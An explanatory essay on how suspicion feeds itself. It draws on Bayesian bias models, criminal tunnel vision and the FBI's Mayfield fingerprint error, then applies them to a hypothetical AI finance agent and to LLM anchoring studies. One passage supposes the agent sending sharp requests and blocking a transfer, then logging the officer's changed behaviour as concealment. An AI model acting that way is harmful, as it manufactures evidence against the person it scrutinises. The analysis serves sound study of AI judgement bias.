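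The model also suggests how an auditor should read a file written by someone biased. With θ = 0.75, an unbiased signal has a likelihood ratio of 3. But a reader who favours guilt, with q = 0.5, will record a sign of guilt 87.5% of the time if the officer is guilty and 62.5% of the time if the officer is honest, so each entry suggesting guilt has a ratio of only 1.4. An entry in the officer's favour keeps its full ratio of 3 to 1, because the bias never creates such entries. In an extreme case from Rabin and Schrag, with q = 0.95, the reader has counted four signals for a hypothesis and three against. The reader is 75% confident in the hypothesis, while an outsider who knew about the bias and saw the tally, but not the order of the signals, would give it a 39% probability. Tallies this even are rare when the bias is so strong.

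Rabin and Schrag's model fits the finance agent badly in one respect, because its reader leans towards whichever hypothesis is above 50%. In March the probability that the officer is guilty is only 5.7%, so their reader would favour innocence and explain away real signs of theft. The biased calculation for the five events instead assumes that a flag can tilt the reading towards guilt even while guilt remains improbable. That could happen if the note records an "irregular payment" and leaves out the 94% chance that the officer is honest, but the 1999 model does not support this extra assumption. Once the changed approval limit takes the estimate past 50%, the model and the calculation both tilt the reading towards guilt.

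### Storing the interpretation and losing the event

Rabin and Schrag take the rate of misreading as given. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, explain misreading by what the reader stores in memory. In their model, some signals clearly favour one hypothesis and others are ambiguous. Ambiguous signals are equally common whichever hypothesis is true, so a reader who remembered them as ambiguous would ignore them. Instead, the reader in the model uses current belief to interpret each ambiguous signal as it arrives, and stores only the interpretation. Later, the reader can't tell which stored signals were clear and which were ambiguous.

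Their worked example can be applied to two colleagues who see the same ten signals about an honest officer. Three signals clearly favour innocence, two clearly favour guilt and five are ambiguous. Each clear signal has a likelihood ratio of 2. One colleague starts out 75% sure that the officer is guilty, and the other 25% sure.

| Belief in guilt | At the start | After storing interpretations | After storing the events themselves |
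|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious colleague | 75% | 98% | 60% |
| Trusting colleague | 25% | 0.5% | 14% |

The clear signals favour innocence by one, so both colleagues should become somewhat less suspicious. But when they store their interpretations, the suspicious colleague records all five ambiguous signals as incriminating and becomes nearly certain of guilt. The trusting colleague records the same five as exonerating and becomes far too confident of innocence, although that conclusion is correct in this case.

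A wrong belief can last for ever when π > (p − ½)/p, where p is the accuracy of the signals before some of them become ambiguous and π is the share that do. This equals Rabin and Schrag's threshold, 1 − 1/(2p), because turning an unwelcome signal into an ambiguous one and then reading it as support has the same effect as misreading it. In the example, p is two thirds and half the signals are ambiguous, which is above the threshold of one quarter.

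A finance agent that stored "logged in at 02:10" can reassess in September how common such logins are among honest officers and among thieves. If they are equally common, the ratio is 1 and the agent's odds stay at 6 to 99. It couldn't make this comparison if it had stored only "suspicious login", because that record omits the time.

The difference matters most when someone clears up the original flag. Suppose the second signature turns up in another folder in October. An agent with a record of raw events removes the ratio of 6 and returns to odds of 1 to 99. An agent with five stored interpretations also removes the 6, but it keeps the combined ratio of 32 from those interpretations. It ends at odds of 32 to 99, a probability of 24%, and still suspects the officer because of notes it wouldn't have written without a flag it now knows was mistaken.

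*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem, "self-reinforcing error", in which an agent stores one firm conclusion from an ambiguous observation. In the paper's example, an agent finds that an online service has timed out, stores the conclusion that the service has failed, and then avoids it, so it never finds out that the service was only busy. The agent can't rebuild the discarded explanation from its memory and has to wait for new evidence. The paper proposes storing several explanations, each with a probability. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an old error affecting what an agent does and the agent writing that influence into a new memory. Only the second gives the finance agent an extra entry to count next time.

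*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) points out that complete histories grow without bound, so an agent that keeps raw records must eventually condense them. A raw record also doesn't guarantee a fair reading. In September, an agent could read all six events at once with the March note at the top of the page, misread the five ambiguous ones, and arrive at 66% again. But the mistake would be confined to that reading, and another reader with the same record could avoid it.

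### Which step is irrational

A serious objection to calling any of this a bias is that prior beliefs should affect how we judge new evidence. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) imagines a friend in Berkeley who reports seeing a coyote near her house, and then imagines her reporting a polar bear instead. Coyotes live in the nearby hills, so the author believes the first report but assumes the second is a mistake, a lie or a hallucination. Treating the two reports differently is plainly sensible, even though they come from the same person. By the same reasoning, it seems reasonable for an agent that knows about the March payment to be more suspicious of a late login.

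It may, in the sense that this officer's login is more likely than another officer's to be a thief's. Rabin and Schrag accept this and locate the mistake one step later, using the example of a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. The teacher can reasonably use a student's earlier work to guess what the student meant, and may also be reasonable in giving a good student a higher mark than a weak student for a similar unclear answer. The teacher goes wrong by then treating the difference in marks as fresh evidence that one student is better, since the teacher's opinion of the students produced that difference.

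In terms of Bayes' rule, an interpretation such as "this login was probably part of a theft" is a posterior. It already contains the prior. What the agent needs for its next multiplication is a likelihood ratio, which owes nothing to how suspicious the agent was beforehand. The irrational step is to put the posterior where the likelihood ratio belongs. The prior then enters the calculation twice, and part of the missing signature's 6 comes back disguised as a login. (An event linked to the flag, such as the second payment to the March supplier, does deserve a different ratio.)

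The polar bear example shows the same mistake in the other direction. Dismissing one report is reasonable. But suppose ten neighbours who don't know each other report a polar bear in the same week, and the listener dismisses each report separately and remembers only "another mistaken sighting". The listener will never believe in the bear, however many people see it, and may even treat the ten mistakes as proof that people in Berkeley imagine bears. Someone who remembered ten reports, each with its modest likelihood ratio, would eventually have enough evidence to call the zoo.

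Fryer and colleagues give another reason why people interpret a signal before storing it. Someone who must act at once, and cares little about long-run accuracy, does nearly as well as possible by reading ambiguous signals according to current belief. A guard deciding whether to stop a visitor, for example, can't wait to be sure. The problem arises when the guard records that guess as an observation. A finance agent seldom has to judge a login so urgently, and it can store the guess and the event in separate fields.

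### When the suspicion dies out

In both models, recovery depends on clear evidence arriving often enough to outweigh the misreadings. If every event is ambiguous and the agent reads them all as signs of guilt, it cannot recover. Clear evidence does help an agent that reads it fairly. Suppose the company finds that the March supplier delivered real goods, which is 20 times as likely if the officer is honest. The biased agent's estimate of guilt would fall from 66% to about 9%, although the correct figure would be 0.3%.

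A reader can also recover by following suspicion less often. In the example with the ten signals, Fryer and colleagues' formula implies that a reader will eventually learn the truth if they interpret ambiguous signals according to their current belief less than two thirds of the time, and the opposite way the rest of the time. Another of their strategies is to interpret ambiguous signals at random for an initial period and only then trust one's own belief. Rabin and Schrag suggest dividing the work among many people. If a thousand people each report one signal, they pass on everything the signals contain, because none of them has yet formed a belief that could bias their interpretation. One person who interprets all thousand may pass on far less.

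Suspicion may also settle at the wrong level. Both thresholds assume that the bias stays constant. Suppose it faded instead, so that the agent gave the login a ratio of 2, the deleted thread the square root of 2, and each later event the square root of the one before. The misreadings could never multiply the odds by more than 4, and the probability of theft would level off just below 20%. Fryer and colleagues find a similar lasting error when they replace yes-or-no signals with measurements on a scale. Their reader moves each measurement towards the current belief before averaging it in. When the first impression and a single measurement are equally reliable, the first impression keeps half its weight however many measurements follow. A reader who first rated an officer's riskiness at 40, when the truth was 10, would settle at around 25.

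It is unclear how closely real readers resemble these imaginary ones. Fryer and colleagues asked 608 people to judge summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty, and their readings were biased towards their earlier opinions. But the bias was strongest for summaries that agreed with those opinions. They read contrary summaries fairly accurately, whereas Rabin and Schrag's reader misreads only contrary evidence. This pattern may not hold in a larger sample.

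In some settings, language models may not cling to their first beliefs. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, gave five leading models a series of laboratory search problems and applied the martingale test to how the models' beliefs changed. Even after the test was corrected for measurement noise, which can make a rational reasoner appear to overreact, the models gave new results too much weight and their earlier beliefs too little. An agent like that might read too much into a late login, but it would also drop its suspicion too readily once the officer produced the missing signature.

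## Tunnel vision in criminal investigations

The best-documented real examples of self-reinforcing suspicion come from police work, where lawyers and psychologists call the problem tunnel vision. *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* (Findley and Scott, 2006) uses the term for cases in which investigators fix on one suspect, select evidence that builds a case against that person, and disregard evidence that points elsewhere. Unlike confirmation bias, which is a habit of individual minds, tunnel vision can affect a whole investigation.

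Findley and Scott drew on more than 170 cases in which DNA testing had cleared a convicted person. Mistaken eyewitnesses, false confessions and faulty forensic work had helped to convict innocent people, and tunnel vision was present in almost every case. Findley and Scott attribute it partly to ordinary human thinking and partly to the pressures of working for one side in an adversarial system. They also argue that the system sometimes teaches it deliberately. An interrogation course that told officers to assume guilt would be an example.

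Tunnel vision can affect what investigators look for, how they interpret what they find, and how they treat evidence that doesn't fit their theory. Any one of these can be biased without the others. For example, a detective might search every suspect's house with equal care and still misread the evidence from one of them.

### What investigators look for

Unlike the reader in Rabin and Schrag's model, who takes whatever signals arrive, a detective chooses where to look. *Let's find the evidence* (2010), a set of three studies, describes the danger as a preference for inquiries that could confirm a suspect's guilt over those that could confirm or exclude another explanation. Suppose a detective finds fibres from a popular brand of carpet in the suspect's car. The fibres look incriminating, but they would look much less so if somebody checked ten other cars in the street and found the same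 fibres in six. A detective who already feels sure of the suspect's guilt has little reason to check, so the fibres stay in the file as evidence.

Questioning a suspect can create evidence as well as uncover it. In *Behavioral confirmation in the interrogation room* (2003), the psychologists Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky paired 52 psychology students acting as suspects with 52 acting as interrogators. Some of the suspects had committed a mock theft and the others were innocent. Regardless of whether the suspect they would question was guilty, the researchers led some interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty and the rest to believe that most were innocent.

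Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pushed harder for a confession. They were also more likely to judge the suspect guilty. They pushed hardest when the suspect was innocent, perhaps because innocent suspects kept denying the theft and the interrogators took the denials as resistance.

In a further stage, neutral observers listened to recordings of the interviews and thought that suspects whose interrogators had expected guilt sounded more defensive and somewhat guiltier. The observers were responding to behaviour that the interrogators' suspicion had helped to produce. Defensiveness might be a sign of guilt in a calm conversation, but almost anyone becomes defensive under enough pressure, so its likelihood ratio as evidence of guilt then falls towards 1.

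Police officers share at least part of this habit with students playing detective. Later experiments put officers and a group of law and psychology students through the same procedure. The officers asked more questions that presumed guilt when the police had already apprehended the suspect, and participants overall rated apprehended suspects as less trustworthy. Like a flag, an arrest records that somebody else was suspicious, but the next person to ask questions may not know how good the reasons were.

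At worst, the pressure produces a false confession. In a review of research on confessions, Kassin, Cleary and colleagues (2025) describe many cases in which innocent people confessed to police and went to prison. A confession is normally strong evidence, so a false one can settle a case that began with a weak suspicion. Anyone who reads the file afterwards will probably think the first detective was right to be suspicious.

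### How they read what they find

In one experiment about a killing, police officers interpreted an ambiguous act, a woman locking an apartment door, to fit the story they had already heard. Officers who had heard about phone threats thought she had locked it to keep the killer from coming back. Officers who had heard a story about jealousy thought the locked door showed that she was the killer.

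Fingerprints ought to leave less room for tunnel vision. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, tested five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints from a real investigation that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the study, independently confirmed that all five pairs matched.

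The five experts had consented to a test at an unannounced time in the next 12 months. During ordinary work, a colleague then showed each expert their own old pair of prints and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing case. The experts had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and were told to ignore the background story. Only one called the prints a match again. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

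No comparison group re-examined old matches without the false story, so some of the four might have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) note in *The forensic confirmation bias* that examiners do sometimes contradict themselves on the same prints. But if they did so one time in ten, at least four of five experts would reverse themselves by chance in only about one in 2,200 such experiments. The story therefore probably had an effect, but five people are too few to measure it well. A 95% confidence interval for the share of experts who would change their minds runs from 28% to over 99%.

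The false story also pushed the experts towards clearing a suspect, whereas a red flag pushes towards suspicion. Dror and colleagues had earlier tested that direction in the laboratory with university students, who were more likely to see a match when unclear prints came with emotional material about a crime. The material had almost no effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly differed. This supports the assumption in Fryer and colleagues' model that beliefs affect how people interpret ambiguous signals but not clear ones.

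### What they do with evidence that doesn't fit

An investigator can read a witness statement correctly and still decide not to believe it. In *Elasticity in Evaluations of Criminal Evidence*, Ask, Reinhard and colleagues (2011) describe earlier experiments in which investigators judged evidence to be less reliable when it contradicted the main theory of a case than when it supported the theory. They call this "asymmetrical scepticism".

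Some evidence is more "elastic", or easier to doubt, than others. Ask, Rebelius and Granhag (2008) studied this difference in *The 'elasticity' of criminal evidence* as a reason why investigators' bias varies with the kind of evidence. Witness testimony is more elastic than a DNA profile, because an investigator can nearly always find something wrong with the light, the distance or the witness's memory.

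Doubting a witness who contradicts the investigator's theory is sometimes reasonable, since a surprising report deserves more scrutiny than an expected one. But a witness who saw a face for two seconds in the dark had a poor view, whether they identify the suspect or rule the suspect out. If two witnesses had that same view and the investigator notes the darkness only for the one who rules the suspect out, that witness will look less reliable in the file than the other.

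Committing to a suspect early can lead people to give later evidence less weight. The psychologists O'Brien and Ellsworth asked people to read a police file and say halfway through who they thought the murderer was. According to *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, nearly everyone named the obvious suspect. A stronger suspect appeared in the second half, but the readers still tended to favour the first. In another experiment by O'Brien and Ellsworth, asking readers to think of reasons why their suspect might be innocent reduced the bias.

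### How the FBI identified the wrong man

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and asked other countries for help identifying the fingerprints on the bag. On 19 March the FBI reported that one print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but it belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) reconstructs the error from thousands of pages of documents and interviews with about 70 people.

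The FBI examiner Terry Green marked features of the Madrid print and searched databases that held the prints of more than 47 million people. Each search returned a list of up to 20 of the closest candidates, and Mayfield was fourth on one list. His prints were in the database because police had arrested him for a car burglary when he was a teenager, although the charge was later dismissed. Green didn't know this history when he made the match, but the computer could not have listed Mayfield without the arrest. It could not list Daoud because his prints were not in the database.

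A search this large tends to find similar prints from different people. If, hypothetically, one person in ten million had a finger that resembled the Madrid print as closely as Mayfield's did, a database of 47 million people would contain about five of them. Ten of the features Green used to identify Mayfield later helped the FBI identify Daoud. After deciding on Mayfield, Green stopped comparing the other candidates on the list, which was normal practice.

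#### Seeing one print through the other

The resemblance then began to affect how Green saw the Madrid print. He had marked seven features in it before seeing any candidate prints. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), he changed his interpretation of five of them after looking at Mayfield's print. He eventually counted 15 points of agreement between the two prints.

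The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. A feature has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if an examiner will reinterpret it to suit whichever print it is compared with, but Green counted these features as if he had found them independently. The FBI now makes its examiners record what they see in a crime-scene print before they look at a suspect's, which is similar to the forensic reform called sequential unmasking.

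The examiners also relied on details as small as single pores. Michael Wieners, a unit chief in the fingerprint laboratory, found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared in a print that the army had taken from Mayfield in 1989, but not in another impression of the same finger from the same day. None of these details turned out to match Daoud's finger. The examiners had treated similar details that didn't match Mayfield as distortion.

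The whole upper left part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's finger, which Wieners said gave him "heartburn from the get-go". FBI rules allowed an identification only if the examiner could validly explain every difference. Green decided that this part came from a separate touch, by another person or by a different part of Mayfield's finger. But the ridges ran smoothly across the gap and the pressure was the same on both sides, as you would expect from a single touch.

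The Inspector General found each explanation for the other differences plausible, but thought there were too many of them. If six independent explanations are each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all six are right is only 26%. Meanwhile, the laboratory was describing its identification as 100% certain.

#### The people who checked the match

FBI procedure required a second examiner to verify every identification. The laboratory chose a retired examiner with 35 years' experience who knew that Green had already found a match. The retired examiner agreed with Green. Wieners, who had told Green during the first comparison that it looked good, also endorsed the result.

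Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences as well as similarities. One decided the comparison was too difficult for the time available. The other was worried about the upper left part, returned the prints for lack of time, and may have mentioned the worry to Green in passing. Neither was an official verifier, and the FBI's later warrant affidavit named only the three people who had agreed.

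Laboratory practice at the time made disagreement unlikely. The Inspector General's 2011 review explains that examiners could choose their own verifiers. If a verifier declined to confirm a match, a supervisor could ask someone else without recording the refusal. A file might therefore show one agreement and no disagreements when the examiners had split evenly.

The Inspector General nevertheless found no compelling evidence that knowing the first verdict had misled the verifier. The verifier declined to be interviewed and had not been required to write down any reasoning, so there was little evidence to examine. The Inspector General gave more weight to a fingerprint expert whom the court appointed in May. This expert had no reason to protect an FBI colleague but also concluded that the print was Mayfield's.

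That is good evidence against loyalty as the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that the earlier verdict had no influence, because the court had appointed the expert specifically to review the FBI's identification, and the expert could have known the FBI's answer without feeling any loyalty to it. The prints may also have been similar enough on their own to fool all four people. Nobody gave the prints to an examiner who didn't know about the match, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

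#### The Spanish objection

Spanish police had doubts from the start, because the other suspects were Moroccans living locally and an American seemed out of place. On 13 April they reported that their own comparison of Mayfield's prints was negative. Green and Wieners looked again, and Wieners searched all ten of Mayfield's fingerprints for the details in the upper left part but did not find them. Both examiners still concluded that there had been a separate touch.

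By 15 April the laboratory had told the FBI's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident", without finding out why the Spanish disagreed. The Inspector General thought the laboratory should have asked the Spanish for their full reasons and given the prints to an examiner who had not yet committed to an answer.

Wieners flew to Madrid six days later to explain the match. The Spanish examiners had found eight similarities but also several differences, including in the upper left part of the print. Wieners offered an explanation for each one. The FBI's representative in Madrid wrote the next day that all the Spanish officials seemed satisfied. Two of those officials later told the Inspector General that nobody on their side had agreed with the FBI and that they had only promised to look again. In its affidavit, the FBI gave the court its representative's more favourable account.

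By then the examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the match had been to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in American washing machine advertisements. The FBI had investigated Mayfield's life only because of the fingerprint match, and the Inspector General concluded that what it learned had probably contributed to the failure to reconsider that match.

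#### How the field investigation fitted around the fingerprint

Agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his office and home. The table lists some of what the FBI found and how its staff explained it.

| What the FBI found | How its staff accounted for it | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the print did not match Mayfield's finger | There had been a separate touch | The print was someone else's |
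| Records showed no foreign travel, and his passport had expired | He might have an alias, or someone else had taken the bag to Spain | He had never touched the bag |
| Weeks of investigation produced no link to the bombings | If guilty, he was "one cool customer" | There was no link |
| He drove slowly and circled his house | He was trying to spot surveillance | He had noticed signs of a break-in |

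Finding no link after weeks of searching should have made Mayfield's guilt seem less likely, because the searches had a better chance of finding one if he was involved. The agents did adjust somewhat. A senior counterterrorism official came to think that Mayfield had probably been an unwitting participant, and by late April one theory was that he had touched the bag in the United States before somebody shipped it. But these theories all still assumed that the fingerprint was his and changed only the explanation for it.

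Mayfield's driving is the clearest case of an investigation producing its own evidence. His wife had noticed footprints in the carpet and blinds out of place, which suggested somebody had been in the house. The agents were probably right that Mayfield was looking for surveillance, but an innocent person might well do that after a break-in. In early May, when reporters began asking about an American suspect, the head of the FBI's Portland office wanted to arrest Mayfield. According to the federal prosecutor there, one reason was that Mayfield seemed to suspect the FBI was watching him.

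The FBI arrested Mayfield as a material witness on 6 May. On 19 May, the court's expert confirmed the FBI's match, and Spanish police announced the same day that the print was Daoud's. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

### How much the human evidence can support

The Mayfield report shows in unusual detail how tunnel vision can work, but one famous failure cannot show how common it is. The 2011 review describes an FBI study in which 99.8% of examiners' identifications were correct. That study covered only parts of the examination process, but it suggests that most identifications are correct.

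The exonerations Findley and Scott discuss have a similar limitation. They are all wrongful convictions, so they cannot show how often tunnel vision occurs in investigations that reach the right answer. Detectives who catch the real murderer also concentrate on one person and stop looking for others. If nine in ten wrongful convictions showed signs of tunnel vision and nine in ten sound convictions did too, those signs would have a likelihood ratio of 1. A researcher who knows that the prisoner was innocent may also see tunnel vision in decisions that were reasonable at the time.

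Some researchers defend the shortcuts detectives use, because police can't investigate everybody and stopping once they have a good suspect may often be sensible. This is a fair defence of narrowing a search, but not of interpreting a locked door as proof of whatever the officer heard beforehand, since that saves hardly any time.

Experiments avoid the problem of selected cases because researchers can compare people who had different expectations of the same evidence. But the samples are often small. Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky averaged only 13 pairs for each combination of expectation and actual guilt. The stakes are also lower than in a real investigation, because a mock theft has no victim and nobody goes to prison for it.

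The results for experts are mixed as well. In a 2009 experiment on verification, misleading context affected fingerprint specialists, but it affected untrained people more. The specialists mostly became more reluctant to reach a definite conclusion, which is much less alarming than three experts reversing their own matches. Together, the experiments make it likely that expectations affect how people question suspects and read unclear evidence, but they don't provide a rate of misreading for Rabin and Schrag's formula.

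### What could carry over to an AI system

Much of this could happen in a system without feelings. An agent can search selectively if it has a suspicion and a choice of files, and it can misread an ambiguous event if an earlier verdict is in its context. Most of the experts in Dror and colleagues' study changed their minds after hearing one false statement from a colleague, even though they had been told to ignore it. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a similar instruction in a system prompt would protect its finance officer.

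An agent that can question people or visibly restrict what they do could also produce evidence the way the interrogators and the FBI did. If the finance agent sends the officer three sharply worded requests about the March payment and blocks a routine transfer, the officer may start phoning colleagues instead of writing to them. The agent could then record the missing messages as concealment. This could happen even if the agent had no human motives, because the evidence would come from the officer's reaction.

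Other parts of tunnel vision seem to depend on human motives. O'Brien (2009), in *Recipe for Bias*, examined how institutional incentives combine with the limits of human reasoning in prosecutors' decisions. A prosecutor who drops a case may have to explain the lost months to a superior, but a language model has no career to protect. Ask and colleagues (2011) tested the idea that contrary evidence causes investigators an unpleasant tension, called cognitive dissonance, which they can relieve by doubting the evidence. Even if a model's answers look similar, there is no good reason to assume that it doubts evidence to relieve such tension.

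An agent can still be biased even though it has no career. Models learn from text written by people, some of whom were defending bad decisions, and may imitate that behavior. A company could also recreate career pressure by rewarding an agent for the number of frauds it reports.

The Mayfield case suggests that such pressure isn't necessary to cause the first mistake. Some of the experts who reviewed the case for the FBI blamed the strain of a high-profile investigation, but the Inspector General found no evidence for this. Under the same strain, the examiners had not identified most of the other prints from Madrid. The initial error came largely from a close resemblance between two prints and from interpreting one in light of the other, which an AI system could also do. The later refusal to reconsider came more from the laboratory's belief that its own examiners were superior.

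## How earlier verdicts pull a language model's next judgement

The FBI never found out how an examiner who didn't know about the Mayfield match would have judged the Madrid print. Researchers can make that comparison with a language model by giving it the same item twice, once with an earlier verdict in its context and once without. Neither attempt affects the other, because the model carries nothing over between them. Researchers have done this hundreds of thousands of times, mostly with routine judgements such as whether a piece of code is ready for use.

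### Anchoring, sycophancy and consistency

Anchoring is the influence of an earlier number, label or verdict on a later judgement that should not depend on it. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described it in people in the 1970s. They spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Typical estimates were 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

 

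An earlier verdict can also affect a model through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If a manager writes that a payment looks suspicious and the model agrees, it may only be deferring to the manager. In the anchoring experiments described below, no user expresses an opinion.

Models also tend to stick to their earlier answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then let it answer again, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer and 13.1% of the time when they left it visible. If the answer was visible and nothing contradicted it, Gemma never changed it. But Gemma gave contrary advice more weight than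 Bayes' rule allows. A finance agent with both tendencies might keep repeating a verdict it can see in its notes, then abandon it too easily when the officer objects.

A flag in a case file can combine these effects. Besides anchoring the agent's judgement, it may pull the agent towards consistency if the agent wrote the flag, or towards sycophancy if the agent's manager wrote it.

### A run of verdicts on other items

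Companies often have a model judge many items in one conversation because it costs less than starting a new one for each. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether the earlier verdicts in such a conversation bias later ones. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code ("Is this code production-ready?"), forum comments and meals. They judged each of 63 test items ten times alone and ten times after each of several histories. Each history contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 other items with correct verdicts, which were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The main experiment took 84,088 calls to the models.

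On average, a history moved the next verdict by about five percentage points, and the model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of comparisons. The shift was statistically significant for 10 of the 12 models. GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the smallest, shifted by about twice as many standard deviations as GPT-5.2.

Earlier verdicts shifted a model's judgements most on the items it was unsure about. When a model had given the same answer in all ten fresh attempts, the average shift was about 4 points. For the items it was least sure of, the shift was 13.5 points, which is a little over twice as large when measured in standard deviations. This is bad for anyone with an ambiguous event on file, because a model is likely to be unsure about it.

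Histories of "no" shifted verdicts more than histories of "yes" did. The average shift on an item, regardless of direction, was 16.9 points after a history of "no" and 11.1 after a history of "yes", a ratio of 1.52. Both figures exceed the five-point average because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel in that average.

The direction of the shifts is less certain than their size. Temkit concludes that models conform, answering "no" more often after a run of "no" verdicts. But the score for "no" histories is negative, which under the paper's formula would imply a move away from the dominant verdict.

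| History | Shift according to Temkit | Shift implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | 11.3 points towards "no" | 11.3 points towards "yes" |
| Half and half | 10.1 points towards "no" | 10.1 points towards "yes" |
| 90% "yes" | 5.3 points towards "yes" | 5.3 points towards "yes" |

Two follow-up tests on code review fit the formula better. In one, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B initially gave "yes" a probability of only 13% or 14%, and "yes" became more likely after either kind of history. In the other, "no" histories moved the same two models' verdicts by 32 to 39 points, probably towards "yes", because "no" was already too likely to rise that much.

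So these models may have become more lenient after a run of rejections. Although the study is good evidence that verdicts depend on what came before them, it is poor evidence that one suspicious verdict makes the next more likely.

### When the verdicts and the facts pull in opposite directions

A history of rejected code shows a model both the bad code and the rejections. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They showed models three similar past cases and asked them to decide refund and claim requests under written policies.

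One customer requested a refund for a computer game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, after an update had removed an advertised feature. The policy guaranteed refunds only for games played for less than two hours and left other requests to discretion. With three past cases marked "deny", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did not approve the request in any of six attempts. When the researchers changed those three decisions to "approve" and altered nothing else, it approved the request all six times.

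The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates over 65 such close calls. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1%.

| Decision recorded on the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by about 42 points. But when no decisions were shown, past cases that deserved approval lowered the rate by 26 points compared with cases that deserved denial. The model may have been comparing requests, so that a customer who had played for three hours looked worse beside three who had played for less than two. The effect was about as large on requests that human annotators thought deserved approval, so it wasn't simply a correction of overgenerous decisions.

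The same opposition might explain the puzzle in Temkit's results. Temkit's earlier verdicts were correct, so every "no" came with a bad item, which could have made the next item look better. Yao and colleagues ran a similar test in which DeepSeek decided three clear cases before a close call. It approved the close call 9.4 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three denials, but the margin of error included zero.

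A mistaken suspicion file resembles the bottom left cell of the table, where past cases deserved approval but were labelled as denials. The labels and the facts both lowered the customer's chance of approval there, and approvals fell to 5.6%. The finance agent's notes likewise attach suspicious labels to events that were not evidence of guilt. The comparison is imperfect because the officer's earlier events were ambiguous, while the past cases plainly met the rules.

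The effect also depends on how similar the past cases are to the new one. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their recorded decisions moved approvals by only 9 points, with a margin of error that reached zero. If agents treat case files the same way, a "suspicious login" note should affect the verdict on another login more than the verdict on a changed approval limit.

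### A wrong verdict on the same item

The finance agent may also have to reconsider an event it has already judged, such as the March payment. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues studied models that are shown an earlier grade for a text and asked to grade it again.

The researchers gave eight models 20 texts to score from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. In one version, the model saw only the text and the marking guide. In another, it also saw an attempt number and a "prior score". That score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text, but the researchers didn't tell the model this. They attempted 192,000 evaluations in all.

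| Model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the drop in score was larger than the choice of texts could easily explain. Larger models weren't reliably less affected. Among the Llama models, the smallest one's scores shifted most, the middle one's least and the largest one's only slightly. The experiment used no prior scores above the pass mark, so it doesn't show whether a flattering score would have raised the grade. The attempt number may also have contributed to the effect.

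In classic anchoring, a lower number pulls the answer lower. GPT-4.1 did this on one summary, where its score fell by about 0.27 for each point taken off the prior score. But on one piece of creative writing, showing any prior score lowered the model's average grade from 5.00 to about 4.36. The grade nearly always began with a 5 without a prior score and with a 4 with one, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. If flags work like the second case, softening "highly suspicious" to "slightly odd" would do little to protect the officer.

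Kapetanovic and colleagues then used real data from a system that checks whether marketing messages follow the rules. People had labelled 441 messages, and an older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those 222 when it judged them without seeing the older model's label, but only 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. Telling GPT-4.1 that the case was a revision, without giving the label, did not cause a similar drop.

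The researchers attached a wrong label to each of the other 219 messages, which the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% without labels to 68.5% with them. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label, it switched to the label's wrong answer on 17 (10.2%).

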